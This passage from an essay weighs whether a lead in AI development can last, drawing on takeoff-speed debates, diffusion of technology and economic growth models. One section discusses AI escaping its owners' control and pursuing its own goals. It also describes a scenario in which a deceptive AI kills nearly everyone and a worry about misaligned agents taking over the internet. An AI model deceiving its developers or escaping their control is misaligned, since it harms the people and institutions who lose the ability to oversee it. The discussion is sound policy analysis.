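Today thousands of researchers publish, change jobs and talk to each other, so discoveries spread between companies. Once AI systems do most of the research, the discoveries happen on one company's computers, and a handful of employees may be enough to supervise the systems. Bostrom pointed out that human organisations have trouble keeping trade secrets, partly because their members have interests of their own. An AI system made of cooperating copies would have no disgruntled staff for a competitor to hire or bribe. But the copies he had in mind are loyal to the AI system, which helps the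 company only if the system is loyal to the company.

Companies may also stop releasing their best systems. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate in December that Chinese laboratories were staying "right on our heels" partly through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one and so requires access to the larger model. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American moves in 2026 to restrict the most capable models to trusted partners, mostly because of security fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* roughly calculates the effect of withholding models. If learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese laboratories, and American laboratories hold each new model back six months longer, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The public would also see new models later, but the gap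 between the two sides' internal models might stay the same or grow.

A follower that drops too far back may be unable to use what it learns from the leader. Bostrom compared it to a cyclist who has fallen too far behind the other riders for them to shield him from the wind. If the leader has moved to different hardware and methods, its latest advance may be useless on the follower's older system. Even a follower that can see a better approach may need many months to switch to it, and by then a takeoff lasting weeks would be over.

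Secrecy has a mixed record of preventing independent discovery. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers had secretly worked out two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered both independently, in 1976 and 1978. A delay of several years would easily outlast Aschenbrenner's takeoff, so the example fits the fast-takeoff view better than the hope of a permanent monopoly on ideas.

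Theft is harder to dismiss, because a stolen model gives a rival many discoveries at once. Aschenbrenner wanted far stricter security at American laboratories for this reason, and the theft in *AI 2027* is a large part of why the gap there is so small. The leader has to start guarding its systems before the takeoff begins, because neither account treats weaker diffusion as an automatic result of a fast takeoff.

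### When the leader can't keep control

If AI improves too fast for rivals to follow, it may also improve too fast for its owners to control. Bostrom himself wrote that in a fast takeoff nobody need notice anything unusual "before the game is already lost", and that the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. In his account, a project gains the decisive strategic advantage, but if its AI pursues its own goals, the AI wins. Comparing the gap between projects with the speed of takeoff therefore gives a reason to expect one winner, but doesn't show that the winner will be the government that paid for the project.

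Many critics of racing start from the possibility that the winner may not be able to control its AI. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described a common view there that the contestants are "competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone". Bauschard made a related complaint that Amodei warns increasingly autonomous systems could escape human control, but assumes when he writes about China that the same systems will obey whichever state builds them.

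One reply is that the rival would run the same risk with less care. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks" that American companies were preventing, meaning that an AI system might act against its makers' intentions. Shultz answered that Amodei gave no evidence that Chinese developers ignore such risks, and that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its own models. A separate worry is what China might do if it keeps control of its AI systems. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has argued that powerful AI could allow authoritarian governments to repress people on a far larger scale because they would no longer depend on human enforcers. That is a reason to want China not to lead, but it doesn't make the American systems any safer.

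The better reply is that a lead buys time for safety work. Aschenbrenner called for a healthy lead partly because it would leave a margin for getting safety right. *AI 2027* centers on whether to use a lead this way. When the American company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it, a committee has to decide whether to slow down with China two months behind. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

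How much time a lead gives for safety work depends on the two lengths Bostrom compared, that of the lead and that of the takeoff. With a six-month lead and a one-month takeoff, the leader could stop just before takeoff, work on safety for five months, and still finish as its rival began. If the takeoff lasted a year, the leader could not finish before its rival began even if it never paused, though it would have more time to study its systems along the way. So the faster the takeoff, the more of the safety work has to be done before it starts, on systems weaker than those the takeoff will produce. To pause in time, the leader also has to recognise that takeoff is about to start, and Bostrom thought it entirely possible that the decisive breakthrough would come unexpectedly.

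Amodei wanted "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, which is about as long as Amodei's worst case might take to arrive and well short of the time he wanted to gain. To lengthen the lead, Amodei proposed tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If those don't add enough months, the rest would have to come from the last step of his plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify.

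## The case that gradual progress lets followers catch up

A lead of six to nine months is worth much less if the follower's systems stay nearly as good as the leader's. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" gives the best-known reasons for expecting this. He expected very powerful AI to arrive and transform the world before incredibly powerful AI existed. Whoever built incredibly powerful AI would therefore face rivals with something close to it.

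In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano reduced the case to two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build, so it comes first, and a worse version of AGI would have "almost as big an impact". He thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano counted a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by today's standards. Suppose two countries of equal size follow this path one year apart. While output doubles every four years, the follower's economy is about 16% smaller than the leader's. Once output doubles every year, the follower's economy is half the size of the leader's. So even a slow takeoff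 can end in a period when a one-year lead creates a large gap. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, as Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Both premises could hold even if the second-best system in the world were the leader's own previous model and everyone else were two years behind. Gradual progress therefore protects followers only if several developers are also close together when the powerful systems arrive. That has been roughly true of the leading AI companies in recent years, but greater secrecy or a shortage of chips could change it.

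Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff, disputed the second premise in a debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that one can nearly always find a weaker precursor, but denied that it has almost as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

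Christiano had already argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or for doing science, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can, so they are less likely to leave a huge gain undiscovered. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can open up many new abilities at once. Since then, companies have found plenty of customers for systems well short of AGI. This fits Christiano's view better, though it doesn't rule out a sharp threshold later.

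### Electricity, cars and stealth bombers

Alexander applied the gradualist view to racing in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), two years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. He was answering people who say that AI is just another technology, so nobody needs to worry about losing control of it, but who also say that safety work would make America lose the race.

Alexander first asked who had won earlier races. Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity and got rich, but America gained no special advantage, and all developed countries now have electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded successful car companies, but Toyota and Tesla are just as important today. Computing had pioneers from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, and the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan. Alexander thought none of this had changed the balance of power, except perhaps briefly, when British machines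 were breaking the German Enigma code.

Alexander compared AI to stealth bombers rather than nuclear weapons. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, but when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes that were slightly less stealthy. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI. He made an exception for a takeoff so fast that a country with a six-month lead gains fusion power and starships overnight. He doubted this would happen while computing power was often the limiting resource. If it did, he thought, nobody would have time to make sure that the AI still did what its makers wanted.

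He concluded that people who reject such a takeoff should treat AI like cars or stealth bombers. It might decide the outcome of a badly timed war, but otherwise a follower can "just steal the tech and catch up". People who accept such a takeoff have good reason to race, but even more reason to worry about control.

The argument works against anyone who holds both of the views he was attacking. As a general case against racing, it does not cover the speeds between an overnight takeoff and the progress of an ordinary technology. Being two years behind means having slightly worse AI only if progress is slow, and continuous progress can be fast. If capability doubles every four months, a two-year lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable as the follower's, without any jump or threshold.

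Alexander made the same distinction later in 2023 in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, where he pointed out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was describing Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is also in this middle range.

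A technology that comes in degrees can also be decisive if the difference between the two sides' versions is large enough. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had tanks and aircraft, but the coalition's were much better.

Another weakness of the civilian precedents is that Alexander judges them by how things stand today. All developed countries have electricity almost by definition, because nobody would call a country without it developed. We can also learn little from the present about the years before a technology had spread. Every industrial country had steam engines by 1900, but British steam gunboats had helped defeat China in the early 1840s.

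### The durable lead assumption

American race policy depends on what Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the durable lead assumption. This is the belief that a country can move faster by dropping safety rules and so gain a technological lead that rivals can't quickly close. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, lists the usual reasons for believing it: frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep advanced chips from rivals, and customers find it hard to switch once they have built a model into their software.

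Abiri argued that China was already catching up with the United States in AI. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. But in a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in the thirteen months to February 2025. Abiri concluded that governments were accepting permanent risks in return for temporary benefits.

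A narrowing gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a shorter lead. Abiri also cites MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Suppose every developer halves its models' error rate every six months and the follower is six months behind. When the leader scores 80%, the follower scores 60%. Eighteen months later the scores are 97.5% and 95%, but the follower is still six months behind. Abiri's figures show that China was keeping up despite having far fewer resources, but they don't measure the lead in months.

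Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the gamble if it brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. This concession matters because, on the fast-takeoff view, even a short lead could bring such benefits.

### How followers catch up

*Published results* are the easiest to copy. Abiri reports that developers released 65.7% of 2023's new foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many uses) as open source, up from 44.4% in 2022. These percentages count models of every quality, so they overstate the share of frontier models that are open. Leaks can also make models public. After someone leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, outside developers soon built a family of models from it.

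Knowing that something works saves a follower from exploring dead ends. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could solve harder problems if it was trained to reason at length before answering, but kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a model of comparable performance and described how it had trained it. A company can keep its method secret, but it can't sell the product without showing rivals that the method works. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward.

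A follower can cheaply get close to the leader's level through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's. Distillation is a poor way to overtake the leader, though, because the follower is imitating a system that already exists.

*Staff moves* spread know-how that nobody has written down. Trade secret law protects specific confidential information, but it doesn't stop researchers from using their general skill and experience in their next job. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year. He also cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. That figure is harder to interpret because it shows where people studied, not where they work now. Those working in American laboratories add to the American lead while they stay, but they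 could take a lot of knowledge with them if they left.

Falling costs help even a follower that learns nothing directly from the leader. According to Abiri, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70% a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's current model in about 23 months. But the leader can also buy more with its budget, as Pilz and colleagues pointed out. If the two budgets stay in the same proportion, the follower therefore stays about 23 months behind.

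A clever follower can do better than the general trend. Abiri gives the example of DeepSeek, which reportedly spent $6 million on training while its American competitors spent roughly $100 million, though he notes that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. He thinks chip shortages pushed Chinese developers to find such savings. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending and patents measure effort, so they are weak evidence of how many advanced chips China can make.

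*Coalitions of followers* can pool what they know. Kokotajlo's model of private hoards, in which the project with the most secret ideas pulls ahead, assumes that the other projects also keep their secrets from each other. If the leader has 30% of the secret ideas and seven rivals have 10% each, every rival is far behind, but any four together have more than the leader. Open-weight models already work a little like this, since each developer can build on what the others release. A formal alliance takes longer. France and Germany set up Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

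Most of these mechanisms help a follower get close to the leader more than they help it overtake. The follower needs its own research to overtake, unless the leader stops. Hiring people, training a model or agreeing on an alliance also takes time, and the delay sets the follower back further when capability is growing quickly.

### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a different reason to doubt the value of inventing something first. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the balance of power shifts when one country puts a *general-purpose technology* to use across its economy more successfully than its rivals. Such a technology can transform many industries and has a lot of room for improvement, but it pays off only once those industries have changed to suit it. (Ding calls this process diffusion,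 in the economists' sense of adoption.)

Electricity is the standard example. Early factories ran their machines from a central steam engine through shafts and belts. To gain much from electricity, owners had to rearrange the factory so that each machine had its own motor, and they needed power stations to supply the current. Ding told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society and have the effect people expected. An eight-month head start in invention is less than 2% of that time.

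The rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914 is the case that best separates invention from adoption. Britain started the period as the leading industrial power, and Germany became a challenger. Political scientists often explain Germany's rise by its success in new industries, above all advanced chemicals. But it was the United States that overtook Britain, in both the size of its economy and its productivity. Ding attributes this to the spread of interchangeable manufacturing, in which factories make parts so precisely that each part fits any copy of the product. American firms took the method from one industry to the next, including sewing machines and bicycles.

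The American advantage at the time was a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, though other countries had better research centres. Investment in land-grant universities, which the government had endowed with public land, created strong engineering departments across the country, not just at elite universities. Entrepreneurs, engineers and researchers also had closer links than in Europe, so a method that worked in one industry soon reached others.

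Ding tells a similar story about Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States. Japan won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and its productivity reached about 90% of the American level, but it stalled in the 1990s. Ding emphasises that Japan was slow to adopt computers and trained too few software engineers, but he accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed. It is hard to isolate one cause with so few cases. America before 1914, for example, also had a huge home market, plentiful raw materials and millions of immigrants.

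Ding's theory supports Alexander's conclusion about inventors but contradicts his premise that technologies like electricity left the balance of power unchanged. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies have changed it several times, though slowly and often not in the inventor's favour. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI.

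*Engines of Power* (2021) argues that electricity changed warfare through a long process that favoured countries with a strong electrical industry. Britain was one of the leaders in military electrification, while Russia's industrial base was too weak to take full advantage of it. If AI follows this pattern, a rising power couldn't leapfrog the United States militarily by acquiring a few advanced systems.

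The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which they think can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. They expect the economic effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but did much worse in hospitals. If they are right, a follower will match the leader's best systems when the leader has only just begun to use them.

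Slow adoption would weaken most ways of turning a lead into power, but it isn't evidence against a fast takeoff. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or ministries to change. Yudkowsky accepted that adoption is slow. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. But he expected the world economy to stay on trend only until an AI became capable enough to get around such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on AI being unable to get around them or otherwise speed up adoption. Schneider raised a milder version of this point with Ding, suggesting that adoption might be quicker this time because the United States already has a national market and plenty of venture capital.

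### A race to adopt

If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, there is still a race, but the leader is the first country to adopt AI widely. That country may not have the best models, just as the United States overtook Britain while others were ahead in research. In 2023 Ding thought that China was much better at innovation than at adoption, which would give the United States an advantage even if a Chinese laboratory briefly had the best model.

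Ding wants governments to help train more people who can adapt existing AI models to the needs of particular businesses, and he suggests investing in community colleges to do this. He would also give universities and small firms better access to computing power, and mentions vouchers that help small companies learn from leading ones. Delaying a frontier model's release by a few months for safety tests would matter very little in a process that takes decades, so Ding's view of the race is easier to reconcile with caution than one in which every month counts.

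Safety rules could slow the adoption of AI, for instance if every hospital needed a separate approval for each new tool. Abiri expects well-designed rules to help more than they hinder, because companies hold back when they don't know what they will be liable for. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI.

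A lead in adoption may also be harder to copy than a lead in models. A follower can steal a model's weights in a day, but it can't copy several decades of engineering education or a reorganised economy that way. British manufacturers could see how American factories worked and buy American machine tools, but more than a century later Britain has not regained its lead in productivity.

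## The case that a lead can last without a fast takeoff

America overtook Britain in productivity more than a century ago and has stayed ahead without any sudden burst of progress. A lead in AI might last similarly if the income and experience it brings help the leader stay ahead. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff came up earlier, has asked whether one country's economy could outgrow all the others combined. RAND has used a more detailed model to look for the conditions under which a lead becomes self-reinforcing.

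### One country against the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson starts from ordinary growth. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant.

Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern if it automates physical work as well as thinking. A country can't manufacture workers today, but with AGI it could spend its output on more AI systems and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them, so growth would keep getting faster. He calls the argument speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

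To see what this would do to a lead, he first supposes that countries neither trade nor copy each other, and that the output of each follows the same hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. On this path, an economy with current output *Y* grows at a rate of *kY* a year, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The larger economy therefore pulls further ahead, even though every country follows the same rule.

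Suppose the follower's output is 1, the leader's is 1.5 and *k* is 0.03. The follower's output then initially grows at 3% a year and the leader's at 4.5%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 22 | 150 | 2.9 | 51 |

The follower is about 11 years behind in every row, because it goes through the same growth later. The equation can't hold much past year 22, when it makes the leader's output infinite. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology, but a leader could dominate well before growth stops. He calculates that, at today's growth of about 3%, an economy 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and are still 14 years apart, the leader is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large.

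Doubling every two years would be unprecedented, but it is much slower than the takeoffs of weeks or months that Bostrom considered. An economy on Davidson's curve doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so it counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Countries trade, and trading partners grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. With that much, it could refuse to trade, or accept only deals that keep it growing faster than everyone else.

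Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past this mark. Britain's share of the world economy rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the United States made a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world, it would produce 72% of world output. A similar gain for China would give it about two-thirds. Britain's rise is weak evidence that such a jump is possible, since it took 400 years and left Britain with only 8% of the world economy.

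America and its allies already have just over half. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, and the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone stayed out. With such a thin majority, the bloc would also pull ahead slowly. Under his equation, it would be twice the size of the rest of the world only after the rest had grown about 25-fold.

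Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States lost access to these, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had produced more than half of world output before, it still would afterwards, and just threatening to end trade might win it a favourable deal. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell.

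An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in about 19 months. At today's growth rate, recovery would take almost 50 years, so Davidson's answer works only once growth is already very fast. The answer also assumes that a break in trade hurts both sides equally, which seems unlikely if the suppliers that are hardest to replace are outside the bloc.

Davidson found that the hardest objection to answer was that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technologies that already existed. A country that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop others from doing the same. It could guard its research, but it could hardly sell robots or chips abroad without foreign engineers taking them apart. Its government would have to forbid many sales that its companies wanted to make, because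 each sale would reduce the country's share of the future world economy even though it made the country richer.

He expects a lot of technology to spread by default. AI is most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of those are outside whichever country leads in AI. For example, American AI systems might show German factory workers how to build better robots. If several American companies offered this service, competition would push down its price and German firms might keep most of the gain. An American company with a monopoly could charge more, but the robots would still be in Germany and would build the next generation of robots there.

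He therefore concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he was unsure whether any country would. He thought the most likely candidate was a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility was a small group that seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. American policy on chip exports and open-weight models is still too mixed to count as a concerted effort to block diffusion.

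Members of such a bloc might also worry about being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubted that this worry would stop them. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and if the leader were a single country, its government could stop any part from splitting off.

Even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world would lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage. In the Forethought essay, he leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. If it couldn't,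 expanding into space would only preserve the lead it already had.

Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world, and thought it possible but unlikely. In his example, a company has a trillion dollars' worth of machines and expects to keep its monopoly on the best AI for nine more months. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double its machines every month. He estimated one doubling a year just after AGI, though he later thought a company might start with AI more powerful than AGI. A company would therefore need a very fast takeoff to outgrow the world, but a country or bloc might not.

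### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson assumes in his equation that larger economies grow faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) instead asks which feedbacks would make a lead grow and how strong they would have to be.

The model tracks up to four gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI systems are, and the deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does in each economy. The hardware gap covers the chips and data centres available to run AI, and the capital gap covers other machines and buildings. These gaps determine the income gap between the two. Sytsma measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the two sides are level and 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much.

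The leader begins with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. Once that advantage has faded, the gaps between leader and follower change only because each gap affects itself and the others. Four of these effects matter most for whether the lead lasts, along with λz, the rate at which the follower catches up in deployment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
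| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if technology diffuses to the follower, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself. It is always negative | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| β | How much a lead in deployment improves the leader's technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the leader's deployment | 0 to 1 |
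| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

When there are enough chips, two equations describe the contest:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

If λx is −0.14 and β is zero, diffusion halves the technology gap every five years. But a lead can grow even though technology diffuses, as long as

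βρ > λxλz

Both λx and λz are negative in this case, so their product is positive. This product represents the forces that help the follower catch up, while βρ represents the feedback loop in which better AI leads to wider use, which improves the AI further.

For example, suppose that λx and λz are both −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.3, and the technology gap is 1. Better technology then widens the deployment gap until it reaches 1.5, where technology adds 0.3 a year and the follower's catching up removes 0.3. At that point deployment adds 0.45 a year to the technology gap and diffusion removes only 0.2, so the lead grows. If β and ρ are 0.1 instead, the deployment gap settles at 0.5. Deployment then adds only 0.05 a year to the technology gap while diffusion still removes 0.2, so the lead fades.

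The condition doesn't include the size of the lead, so any lead grows with the first set of numbers and shrinks with the second. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It resembles the growing hoard of private ideas in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, except that the leader learns by putting AI to use.

A chip shortage can entrench the leader, even though it limits how much AI the leader can deploy and so might seem to help the follower. In this hardware-reinvestment loop, the leader earns more, buys more chips, runs more AI, learns more from it and so earns more again. If chips are short and capital adjusts quickly, a lead grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ), where λh is how the hardware gap changes by itself. Slow-moving capital delays a lead's effect on income, but when chips are plentiful it can't turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

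Sytsma illustrates the model with four invented cases, or archetypes, which all begin with the same six-month advantage.

| Archetype | λx | β and ρ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 and 0.1 | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4 | The lead lasts but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 and 0.9 | The lead becomes very large |
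| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.1 and 0.1 | The lead becomes very large |

The income gap ends up about as large in the flywheel case as in the intelligence explosion, even though technology spreads quickly and AI workers are no more productive than human ones. But the flywheel case assumes a β of 0.9, which is extreme. At that value, a leader with a deployment gap of 1 improves its technology about 2.5-fold a year relative to the follower's, before accounting for diffusion.

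The stable-gap case is closer to what people usually mean by a lasting lead, but the gap is stable only because chips are scarce. Its βρ is 0.08 and its λxλz is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if chips were plentiful. With the shortage, the equations imply that a fourfold lead in technology would take roughly 30 years to shrink to a twofold one.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI. He therefore ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

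| Head start | Runs in which the follower catches up | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

Each range covers the results for slow-moving and fast-moving capital. About a fifth of runs converged however long the head start was, and a longer head start mainly made the outcome more severe. This steady share could have been predicted without the simulations, because the conditions for a lead to grow depend on the feedbacks and not on the head start. In this model, racing to gain a few extra months therefore never turns a lead that fades into one that grows.

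In the remaining runs (16% to 38%, depending on the head start and the type of capital), the leader and follower diverged but did not reach the 100-fold gap. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. A lead that grows in theory can therefore stay modest for a long time.

In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, AI progress reinforced itself (λx was positive). Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. Only two depended on the flywheel alone, because leaders usually ran short of chips as they deployed more AI. Sytsma's summary of the research, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

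Sytsma classes every run with a positive λx as an intelligence explosion, but the feedback can be mild. If λx is 0.1, the feedback alone takes seven years to double the technology gap. The model also tracks only the gap between the two sides, not how quickly either side improves, so it doesn't represent takeoff speed. Some of the 1,942 runs may therefore describe a lead that grows during a fairly slow takeoff, and the other 82 probably undercount the cases in which a lead lasts without a fast takeoff.

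### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's AI research and restrict its hardware supply. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

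| Policy, from weak to strong | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3% to 12% | 30% to 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3% to 0.8% | 10% to 19% |

Denial worked much better when the leader was ahead because of accumulated hardware and experience, though that result comes from only about 80 runs. It did poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because of how Sytsma defined the policy. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a run that starts at 0.2 continues at 0.14 and keeps diverging. Denial changes the sign of λx only in runs that start between 0 and 0.06, which is 12% of the positive range. A policy that did more to stop the leader's AI systems from doing AI research might have a much larger effect.

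He concluded that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The self-reinforcing runs support this best. In those runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and the strength of denial made a large difference. At the fivefold gap, tripling it raised the success rate from 30% to 93%.

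It is harder to say how a real follower would carry out such a policy. The United States can restrict China's supply of chips because it and its allies control much of the equipment needed to make them, but the United States is also the leader. China would need to control another essential input, such as refined rare earths.

### How much depends on the chosen ranges

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the 4,000 runs (roughly 2,500) assumed self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. About 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The headline result, that around half of all runs reached that gap, therefore depends mostly on how often he assumed that AI progress reinforces itself.

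If only one run in ten had assumed this, and the two success rates had stayed the same, about 13% of all runs would have reached the 100-fold gap. The overall shares reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He doesn't present them as forecasts, but in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the summary, he uses them to argue that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 5%, unless assuming self-reinforcing progress is itself unexceptional.

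The upper limit of 0.50 is also uncertain. Sytsma derived it from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. If only a twentieth stayed, the limit would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the draws would be positive.

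The estimate also doesn't quite match λx, the quantity he used it for. It describes how much the leader's technology pulls ahead each year, whereas λx is multiplied by the existing gap. The two agree when the technology gap is 1. When the gap is larger, the leader in the model pulls away faster than the estimate implies, which inflates the number of extreme outcomes.

Other simplifications favour the leader. Sytsma leaves out alliances and third countries, and assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. He also assumes that the follower doesn't put more effort into copying as it falls further behind. He notes that if it did, the two countries would diverge in fewer cases, and the gap in those cases would end up very large but limited.

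The condition itself doesn't depend on the ranges. It shows that two people who agree that technology diffuses can still disagree about whether a lead lasts, because they have different beliefs about β and ρ. Ding's history of electricity suggests that ρ may be low at first, because adoption is slow. Nobody yet knows how much use by a country's own hospitals and factories improves its models.

### Chips when progress is slow

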